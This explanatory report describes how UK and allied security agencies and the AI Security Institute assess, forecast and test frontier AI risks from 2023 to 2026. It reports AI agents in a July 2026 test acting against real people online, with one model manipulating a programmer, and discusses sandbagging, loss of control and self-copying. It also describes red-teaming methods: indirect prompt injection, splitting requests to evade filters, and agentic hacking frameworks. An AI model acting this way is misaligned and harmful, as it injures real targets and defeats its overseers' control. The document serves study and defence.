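# How UK and allied national security services assess and respond to frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2026

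## The agencies involved and the risks they are asked to judge

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out plans by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for a state testing body. The paper acknowledges that the term "frontier AI" is contested and uses it to mean "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". It also allows for narrower systems that do a single task, where they could do great harm.

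Since 2023 the intelligence and security services of the UK and its allies have begun to include frontier AI models in their threat assessments. The closest of these allies are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US, which together with the UK form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Officials publish forecasts of what AI will let attackers do, help test models before companies release them, and have started to warn ministers about systems that people may fail to control.

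### How frontier AI becomes a security problem

The most familiar worry is misuse, where a person who already means harm gets help from a model. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, listed the main cases in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025): chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A terrorist group might want help with several of these.

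Security services need to know how much difference a model makes, because plenty of dangerous information is already on the internet. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, therefore look for "uplift", which AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes as help beyond what a person could get from ordinary searching or the dark web. In cyber security, the models' raw ability is now considerable. In an August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI told applicants that frontier models can work through multi-step attacks, find and exploit software flaws, and work on their own for days.

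A company can refuse a dangerous request to its closed model or close a user's account, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute reports on its homepage that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the cyber abilities that testers find in a closed model today in about half a year, whatever safeguards the closed model's maker has added.

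Loss of control, unlike criminal misuse, can happen without a criminal. The term covers situations in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. In its 2023 paper, DSIT named the abilities that would make this possible: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. Officials also wanted to track whether AI could help build more powerful AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

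In 2023 much of this was speculative, and ministers admitted that the existence of some of these risks was contentious. There is now at least one small, real case from inside the British government. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times on several models. The models worked as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, and staff had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In ten of the runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. But the agents had already acted by the time staff were alerted by unusual data leaving their research systems.

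The remaining danger comes from other states, and is the closest to traditional intelligence work. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without paying to train it. States can also race each other, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to build faster and check less. Kyle's statement reflected some of this rivalry. He wanted the democratic world to keep its lead in AI, and he wanted AISI to test models from any country.

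These risks can overlap. AISI's researchers plan to test whether an AI system could itself break into a developer's network and take the model weights, which would be both theft and loss of control.

### What each British body does

MI5, the domestic security service, investigates terrorism and the activity of hostile states inside the UK. MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service, runs human sources abroad. GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency, intercepts communications and works on codes and computer networks. AI is not the main business of any of them, but each encounters it through its existing work. For example, MI5 would have to deal with a foreign service that tried to steal from a London AI laboratory, MI6 would have to answer a minister's question about what AI another government intends to build, and GCHQ would have to deal with a hacking group that had started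 to automate its attacks.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the public-facing part of GCHQ. It assesses cyber threats and advises on how to defend against them. Kyle called it the UK's national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". Because it advises the public, outsiders can learn its views much more easily than those of the rest of GCHQ.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the science and technology organisation of the Ministry of Defence. It has a part in AI testing because someone has to know whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, however fluent and detailed, would work. Very few people outside government may lawfully know that. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can test for national security dangers, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge.

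AISI is the newcomer, and it is not an intelligence agency. It measures what models can do, studies how to make them safer, and passes its findings to ministers, security partners and allied governments. It works through voluntary agreements with companies and has no say over whether they release a model. It also cannot compel a company to hand one over, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

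### Judging a threat and measuring a model

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about who wants to do harm, whether they are able to, and how likely they are to try. Analysts base it on secret and public sources, which nearly always leave gaps. British analysts word their conclusions using the probability yardstick, a scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, so that ministers all read them the same way. Outsiders may see the conclusions but rarely see the evidence behind them.

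A model evaluation is closer to an experiment, in which testers give a model a task under fixed conditions and record what happens. DSIT defined it as a systematic assessment of "safety-relevant properties", and officials added that it is not a pass/fail test. An evaluation done before the model's public release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. Cyber evaluations may use a cyber range, a practice network where testers can try attacks safely.

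One of AISI's simpler evaluations measures how readily models help with crime. AISI staff worked with other parts of government to write questions seeking technical help, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the questions to make a large set and ran it on a range of models. Another language model then sorted the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A high share of substantial replies suggests that a model complies too easily, but it does not show that criminals have asked such questions or that the advice would work. AISI also noted that the tests so far used only text, allowed only one exchange, and measured only willingness to answer.

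AISI has found that quick automated tests often miss the full extent of what a model can do, so it also has specialists in cyber security and AI test models by hand. A model might also hide what it can do. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), who was then running AISI, described experiments to detect "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms during a test.

The cyber programme combines the two kinds of work. AISI works with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, another government partner, using knowledge of real attackers to identify attacks that could cause serious harm. Researchers work out which abilities a model would need to make such an attack possible, and how much skill its user would still need. They then test for those abilities and draw again on knowledge of real attackers to translate the results into terms that a risk assessment can use.

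A model may have an alarming ability that no hostile group has the wish or the means to use, so a government would struggle to know which abilities to worry about from measurements alone. If it relied only on intelligence, it would tend to learn about a new ability after somebody had used it, or have to take the developer's word. DSIT hoped evaluations would give early warning, though it accepted that they might never find the full limits of a model's abilities.

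Testing matters much more for loss of control, where it has to supply most of the evidence, though incident reports help. Intelligence services are good at finding out what people intend, by intercepting their messages or recruiting someone close to them, but if the danger is the system itself, there may be no human plot to discover. The older agencies have not traditionally tested models, which seems the strongest reason for them to need a body like AISI.

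### AISI's origins, money and people

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and technology secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. That November the government hosted the first major international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The research team moved to the institute, while the Taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT as policy work. DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025.

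By July 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Most of its 2026 salary offers to programme managers were between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the private sector pays more.

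DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. AISI's ["About" page] still lists £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is twice the planned yearly budget of £60 million, so its effect depends largely on how many years it has to cover.

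AISI is linked to the intelligence world through its staff. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a senior post in DSIT in 2025. Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont led the institute until August 2026, then returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

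The people who followed him have policy backgrounds. Henry de Zoete, the new director, was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the British work on the Bletchley summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams. AISI has called both men its "Directors", but the government biography *Nate Burnikell* gives his formal title as Chief Strategy Officer.

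The AI Security Institute is therefore no longer led by an intelligence officer, but it still has ties to the national security community at lower levels. It says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from that community, and its advisory board includes national security leaders. In August 2026 it sought a programme manager for its cyber team, who would have to pass government security vetting before starting.

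### Which department AISI belongs to

Official pages differ on which part of government AISI belongs to. AISI started in DSIT, and in late November 2026 the footer of its website still placed it there. But the government broke up DSIT in the summer. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July 2026, announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* said it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that brings together No. 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

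The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office. The government's page for the institute listed it there in November 2026, and the page for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes a department that "existed until 2026". AISI's own website is out of date. The two July announcements are compatible, since the new unit contains the core of the Cabinet Office.

The move puts AISI nearer to the Prime Minister and beside a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to spread the use of AI and get economic growth from it. DSIT also combined promoting AI with testing it, so the tension between the two roles is not new, but it now arises much closer to the top of government.

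### Dates to keep in mind

- **October 2023:** The UK government publishes *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* ahead of the Bletchley summit.
- **October 2025:** The head of MI5 speaks publicly about AI systems that might escape human control.
- **June 2026:** The Five Eyes agencies issue a joint warning about frontier AI.
- **28 July 2026:** AISI discovers that agents in one of its cyber tests have acted against real targets.
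- **November 2026:** AI models take over a hardened computer network in a test.
- **29 November 2026:** De Zoete and Burnikell, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, write to the Prime Minister; No. 10 publishes the letter the next day.
- **5 December 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their unreleased models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

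## The threat assessments the UK has published, from October 2023 to November 2026

The British government has published four sets of forecasts about how AI will help people who want to harm the country. The first, in October 2023, was a group of papers on the whole range of AI risks. The other three are assessments of AI in cyber attacks, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The early forecasts ran to 2025 or 2027, so outsiders can already compare some of them with what happened.

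### The October 2023 papers

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in a speech on AI that the government was publishing its analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He called publishing this analysis highly unusual.

The main paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided the risks into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. A shorter paper, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, looks much more like the work of intelligence analysts and opens with a list of key judgements. The analysts thought that until 2025 generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or computer code, would mostly amplify existing risks, though it would make some threats much faster and larger. They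 were almost certain that it would let less skilled attackers do things they previously could not. They expected digital harms such as hacking, fraud and impersonation to come first, and some threats to emerge that nobody had foreseen.

Sunak described loss of control as the most extreme and least likely of the dangers, and told people not to lose sleep over it yet. The NCSC's later assessments cover only cyber attacks, so they leave out loss of control and chemical and biological weapons. Evidence of whether the agencies have changed their minds about non-cyber risks comes mostly from speeches, letters and test results.

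### How the NCSC reaches a judgement

A team called NCSC Assessment writes the NCSC's cyber forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) lists what the team works from: classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and open sources. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) give nearly the same list.

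Analysts need all of these sources because each leaves something out or can mislead. An intercepted message may reveal what a hostile service is planning, but agencies cannot intercept every message. Security companies see attacks on thousands of customers but often cannot tell who is behind them. When a university team shows that an AI technique works in a laboratory, that does not show that any criminal has tried it. Advertisements on a criminal forum are easy to read, but the seller may be lying.

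The published assessments include some of the reasoning behind their judgements. In 2024, for example, the NCSC judged it likely that AI would add to the threat from ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Ransomware gangs often get into a victim's network by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. AI was already making phishing messages more convincing, so more gangs would get in. Readers can follow and dispute every step of that argument without access to secret information.

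Other judgements are much harder to dispute. The NCSC did not attach sources to individual judgements in either the 2024 or the 2025 assessment, so readers can't tell whether a claim is based on a single informant or a large public study. The published text may also leave things out. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 assessment, told an NCSC conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported.

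### The probability yardstick

The probability yardstick has seven terms, each with its own range. Analysts across government share it through a body called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
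| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who privately thinks the chance is 77% has to choose a side.

The NCSC's probability terms stand for numerical ranges, which can change how its judgements read. In May 2025 the NCSC called it "unlikely", meaning a 25% to 35% chance, that anyone would develop fully automated advanced cyber attacks by 2027. The operator of a power station would be unwise to ignore a risk of that size. In the same document the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", a little under an even chance, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve. Its best-known forecast from November 2026, that an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure is "highly likely" by 2028, leaves a 10% to 20% chance of no such attack.

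Probability terms often get lost when a forecast is repeated outside the assessment. The NCSC's press office left the probability out of the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), which describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), uses "will face" in the headline and "likely" in the text, where the NCSC had written "highly likely".

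The NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 against known flaws in the old technology that runs much of the country's infrastructure. The event summary in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published after a June 2026 speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, describes this as "likely". According to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a parliamentary answer three weeks later described it as highly likely. Either the NCSC became more confident in those weeks or somebody paraphrased loosely. The difference would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on replacing old equipment.

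Forecasts are hard to check even when they are worded precisely. If something "unlikely" happens, the analysts may still have been right, since they gave it up to a 35% chance. A fair test would take dozens of "unlikely" forecasts and check whether about three in ten came true, but the NCSC has not published enough of them. The NCSC also tends to express the most confidence in its least specific judgements. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", but they concern such things as attackers becoming more efficient, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove this.

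### From phishing in 2024 to software flaws in 2025

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception. Language models could write fluent messages without the spelling mistakes that often reveal phishing. They could also summarise stolen files, helping thieves find the valuable ones sooner.

The assessment includes a table of how much "uplift", or added ability, AI would give attackers over two years. The analysts sorted attackers into three groups: highly capable states; other states, commercial hacking firms and organised criminals; and novices. They gave the top rating, significant uplift, only to novices, and only for phishing and similar tricks, noting that novices were starting from a low base. For lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from the first compromised computer to others on the network, they expected minimal uplift for the two stronger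 groups and none for novices.

Much of this caution came from the need for training data. The NCSC thought that a model could write malware that evades security filters only if its makers trained it on good examples of working attack code. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model. It expected everyone else to depend on human experts for the harder parts of an attack. The whole forecast also assumed no major breakthrough towards "transformative AI", such as systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The NCSC told readers to keep that assumption under review.

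By its 2025 assessment, sixteen months later, the NCSC's main concern had shifted to AI that helps find software flaws and write code to exploit them, which it judged would highly likely be the most significant development. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix and that the software's maker probably does not know about. Even after the maker releases a fix, attackers can use the flaw against anyone who has not installed it. The time between public disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further.

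This most affects organisations that are slow to update. A bank may install a fix overnight, but a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update the computers that control its pumps. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI tools for defence by 2027, so it was almost certain there would be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large number that did not.

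The analysts also changed their view of who would gain from AI. They still believed that only highly capable states could make full use of it in advanced operations, but they were almost certain that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. They expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on AI products, including products made for security testing, and sell the result as a service.

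AI systems had also become targets, a subject the NCSC had left out in 2024. Companies were connecting models to their files and machinery, which gave attackers new ways in. One is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model later reads. The NCSC also saw a risk that developers rushing to lead the market would put release dates ahead of security.

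Near the start of its 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote, "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, that means it saw a better than even chance of a technical development it had not foreseen.

### The forecasts to 2028

*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the series to 2028. The NCSC's most widely reported forecasts for that period are in its Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026. The agency considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

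The NCSC gives the same probability to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations by then (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). In his speech that day, Horne singled out China, which he said "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and is best positioned to do so (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

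This is less of a break with the earlier assessments than the headlines suggest. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the Annual Review, describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities.

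How easy the ransomware forecast is to fulfil depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. Ransomware gangs have attacked hospitals and energy companies for years, so another attack on infrastructure by 2028 would surprise nobody. If "AI-powered malware" covers any malicious program that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, 80% to 90% seems too low. If it means a program that uses a model to choose its next step while running inside a victim's network, the forecast is much bolder.

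The deadline is also unclear. "By 2028" could mean before that year begins, as EconoTimes interpreted it, which would leave 14 months. The NCSC's press office wrote "within two years", which runs to November 2028.

States are almost certainly willing to attack infrastructure, with or without AI. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, and the NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers. It believed about three-quarters had links to states, EconoTimes reported.

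The table sets the main judgements of the series side by side. The last row draws on the Annual Review.

| Document | Period covered | Where AI helps attackers most | Who gains | A forecast with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI paper, October 2023 | To 2025 | Digital crime, including hacking, fraud and impersonation | Less skilled attackers especially | Less skilled attackers almost certain to manage attacks once beyond them |
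| NCSC, January 2024 | About two years | Phishing and other deception, sorting stolen data | All groups, with novices gaining most in phishing | AI almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks |
| NCSC, May 2025 | To 2027 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly capable states first, then a wider range of groups | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely |
| NCSC, Annual Review, November 2026 | To 2028 | Using known methods faster and on a larger scale | States and criminals, with China best placed against infrastructure | AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure highly likely |

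### The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

On 24 November, three weeks after the Annual Review, the NCSC reported that attacks of roughly this kind were already increasing. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post written with the NCSC's David Chismon, Kris B and Ellen (2026) described what the agency had been seeing since September. Martin (2026) gave a fuller account of the post in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

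The attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself and use each result to decide what to try next. Security professionals built them for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework is Artex. Attackers reportedly used it in October to compromise the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

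Organisations in several sectors have reported attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, described AI agents trying many of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave the intruders a foothold inside the network, which they could exploit by hand or with more agents.

None of the weaknesses were new, and a typical attacker could already get the hacking tools that the agents ran. The NCSC nevertheless described "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because agents give attackers more labour. A human intruder gets tired, skips dull checks and moves on to an easier victim, whereas an agent can test every forgotten password and neglected server for very little money. It may find in minutes something that had gone unnoticed for years.

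So far the agents have also been noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and the NCSC believes that basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That finding may be slightly optimistic, since the agency is least likely to hear about quiet attacks. The NCSC warned that future frameworks could be stealthier.

According to Martin, officials acknowledged at the launch of the Annual Review earlier the same month that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. This does not necessarily contradict the post, because officials were talking about whether attackers were exploiting the new flaws, while the agents in the November post were using old ones. The Review also covers the year to 31 August 2026, and the rise began in September.

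"Marked" is not a term on the yardstick, and the NCSC attached no figure to it, so an outsider cannot tell whether it means fifty incidents or five thousand.

### How the earlier forecasts have held up

The most clearly successful forecast was that AI would strengthen old methods before it produced new ones. The government's analysts made it in October 2023, and the NCSC repeated it in 2024 and 2025. Three years later, according to Constantin's report on the Annual Review, 88% of incidents at large organisations still began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. The agents of autumn 2026 also fit this pattern.

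The NCSC also correctly predicted in May 2025 that attackers would adapt open models and the tools of professional security testers. The attackers described in November 2026 did both. Its 2024 assessment was less exact. The NCSC then thought it almost certain that skilled groups would build AI tools and sell them to the less skilled. Some probably did, but in 2026 attackers could also take software that security professionals had made.

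The forecast about finding software flaws came true well before 2027. Horne said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. In late October, governments and companies rushed to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that the Associated Press described as vital to 70% of websites. Researchers had found both with the help of AI. These are mostly cases of people finding flaws in order to fix them. The NCSC had also forecast that skilled attackers would find more zero-days, but there is much less public evidence of that.

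Some of the 2024 forecasts were right only for a short time. The NCSC thought it highly likely that any limited help with writing exploits and moving through networks would go to groups that were already capable. Its two-year forecast ended in January 2026, eight months before the agency began to see AI agents that let people with modest skills automate much of an intrusion. An organisation that relied on this cautious forecast to plan its defences for 2026 would have been badly prepared.

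The forecast most likely to fail is the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The agents of autumn 2026 could do much of an attack alone, but they were easy to detect and relied on known weaknesses, so most specialists would not call their work advanced. The NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December, after AI models took over a hardened network in a November test. Success in a test does not show that a real attack would succeed, and real intruders may not have models as strong as those tested. Still, the NCSC would struggle to defend "unlikely" if it made the forecast again today.

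The most confident forecast of 2024, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, is difficult to check. *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly* (Cueto, 2025) reports that the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in its 2025 review, more than double the year before. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC counted 80, out of 1,831 reports. These totals do not separate out the attacks that involved AI. They also omit attacks that victims did not report, and AI may be adding many small attacks that never count as nationally significant. Neither the rise in 2025 nor the steep fall in 2026 therefore shows whether the forecast was right.

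Outsiders cannot check some of the other judgements, because they cannot find out whether a foreign state has collected enough malware to train a model, or whether intelligence on China's intentions justifies "highly likely". They also cannot check the forecast that attackers would train AI on stolen data to make their operations more precise, because a victim might notice that an attack was well aimed but never learn why.

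As for technical surprise, the Five Eyes agencies said in a joint June 2026 statement that the timeline for AI to transform cyber operations was "not years, it is months". Only thirteen months earlier, the NCSC had been forecasting to 2027.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In September 2026 David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026). It opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

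*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that attackers gain more from AI because they know at once whether an attack has worked. An exploit either opens the system or fails, and successful malware sends a signal back to its owner. AI agents do well on tasks like this because they can keep trying until they succeed. Defenders get no such feedback, since a quiet week might mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed.

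Mistakes are also more harmful for defenders. An attacker usually loses very little when an attack fails. But a defender's agent works on live systems that a business needs, and if it installs a faulty update or blocks the wrong traffic, it can shut the company down as thoroughly as a hacker could. Chismon said a board of directors might see little difference between the two, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Somebody therefore has to approve each important action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while defenders tried to catch up through automation.

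Six weeks later, in the Annual Review, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". It reasoned that defenders own or operate the network, so they can put sensors on it, change it and decide what behaviour is acceptable, while an intruder has to work in an unfamiliar network that someone else controls. It added that the advantage "is not a given" and would require investment and disciplined use of AI.

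The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Chismon was writing about how freely each side can use AI agents at the moment, while the Review is about which side has the stronger position if it uses AI well. Chismon also thought defenders could already do a good deal, starting with low-risk jobs such as having a model summarise threat reports for human analysts. They could then judge each further step by how far its effects would reach, how critical the system is and how easily someone could undo a mistake.

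Both arguments rest on the fact that defenders own the network, which lets them watch everything and change the rules but also means that every error harms them. A company can reduce that harm, for instance by testing changes on a copy of its systems first or by limiting its agents to actions that are easy to reverse. Attackers have no similar way to gain control of a network before they break in. This is a good reason to think that defenders' problems with AI are more temporary than attackers', although Chismon regards safe autonomous defence as unsolved and the NCSC has given no date for solving it.

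The two views still differ on the near term. "Will remain" implies that defenders are ahead now, and Chismon's argument gives little support for that. The events of autumn 2026 partly support both views. Attacks rose, as Chismon had predicted, but they were noisy and preventable, as one would expect if defenders had the advantage and many had failed to use it.

How much AI helps defenders also depends on who they are. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, describes how AI could help organisations harden their systems and detect threats. A large bank with its own security team can take that advice, but a hospital running software that its maker no longer updates can do much less, because it may not be able to fix its own network or even know everything that is connected to it. Horne said that British organisations had "got away with doing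 tech on the cheap" for decades, which suggests that a great many of them are in a position more like the hospital's.

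## How the AI Security Institute gets access to models and tests them

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) want to examine a model before its public release and see what it can do with its safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can do neither, so AISI needs the developer's help, which no British law obliges the developer to give. AISI relies instead on promises that companies made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and on written agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

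### From Bletchley to written agreements

At Bletchley, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute before release. Six months later, some had not done so. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found that the institute could not access some developers' models for the tests that were meant to be a focus of its work. In a statement on Wired-Gov, the committee said it wanted the next government to name those developers publicly.

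Bad publicity is about the only penalty for a company that breaks a voluntary promise. AISI is badly placed to impose it, because criticising a company publicly could jeopardise AISI's access to that company's next model.

Access improved in late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart ran their first joint pre-deployment tests. The written agreements with the three large developers followed. Joint testing lets a company prepare one set of materials for two governments. It also helps Britain, because nearly all the companies whose models AISI most wants to test are American, and the US government has far more influence over them. But the arrangement works only while the two governments want the same thing, as became obvious in 2026.

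Early testing had become routine by September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of the tests of a new model that month.

### What a developer hands over

A developer may give AISI an early version of a model, a version with safeguards removed, and technical information about how the system works.

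The version without safeguards matters because testers learn very little about a model's abilities from a refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to stabilise a nerve agent may still be capable of explaining it, and somebody who steals its weights or finds a cleverer way of asking could get the answer. Testers can therefore question the unprotected version first to measure its ability, then see how much effort it takes to get the same answers from the version that the public will use.

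Technical information makes that second job quicker. For instance, if testers know that a filter checks each message separately, they can try spreading a forbidden request over several messages. A criminal without that information might need weeks of trial and error to find the same gap.

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the early version AISI tested may differ from the one people end up using. Testers who get a model very early give the company time to fix what they find, but they learn less about the final product.

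AISI receives models in this unprotected state. In its July 2026 cyber tests that went wrong, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without safety filters tried to manipulate a real programmer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A company that hands over such a version has to trust the testers' security as well as their intentions. It also risks its reputation, since the headline about AISI's test named Anthropic.

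AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once it has been released, but by then it is too late to influence the release. To test the model early enough to act on the findings, AISI needs the developer's cooperation, as it does for a closed model.

### What AISI tests and who helps

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas of testing: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Autonomous behaviour covers what a system does when it works without close supervision. Human influence includes persuasion. The concern is that a model could change what very large numbers of people believe or do.

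AISI's scientists cannot judge all of this alone. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in February 2025 that they work with the defence laboratory Dstl on models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, which are those useful for both peaceful research and weapons (Kyle, 2025). For the cyber tests they draw on the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

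The biology and chemistry tests probably depend most on this help, because an ordinary chemist might miss the one wrong step that ruins a long, confidently written set of laboratory instructions.

Testing continues after a model's release because people find new uses for the model and new ways round its safeguards, and because tests sometimes produce unexpected results that need explaining. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation and examined how the model reasoned about whether its targets were real.

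### What happens to the results

AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can use them to strengthen a model's safeguards or decide how to release it. Ministers, security partners and allied governments also see them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the annual report of AISI's former parent department, say the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

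That is good evidence that the testers find real problems, but weaker evidence that products became safer, because a vulnerability can be trivial or a repair can be poor. The government says that developers have used AISI's results to improve safeguards, including those for cyber tasks and AI agents. Developers still decide whether their repairs are good enough, even when AISI disagrees.

AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, combining the results of two years of tests on leading models. AISI wanted to give people a clear account of what frontier AI could and could not do, and to counter both hype and misinformation.

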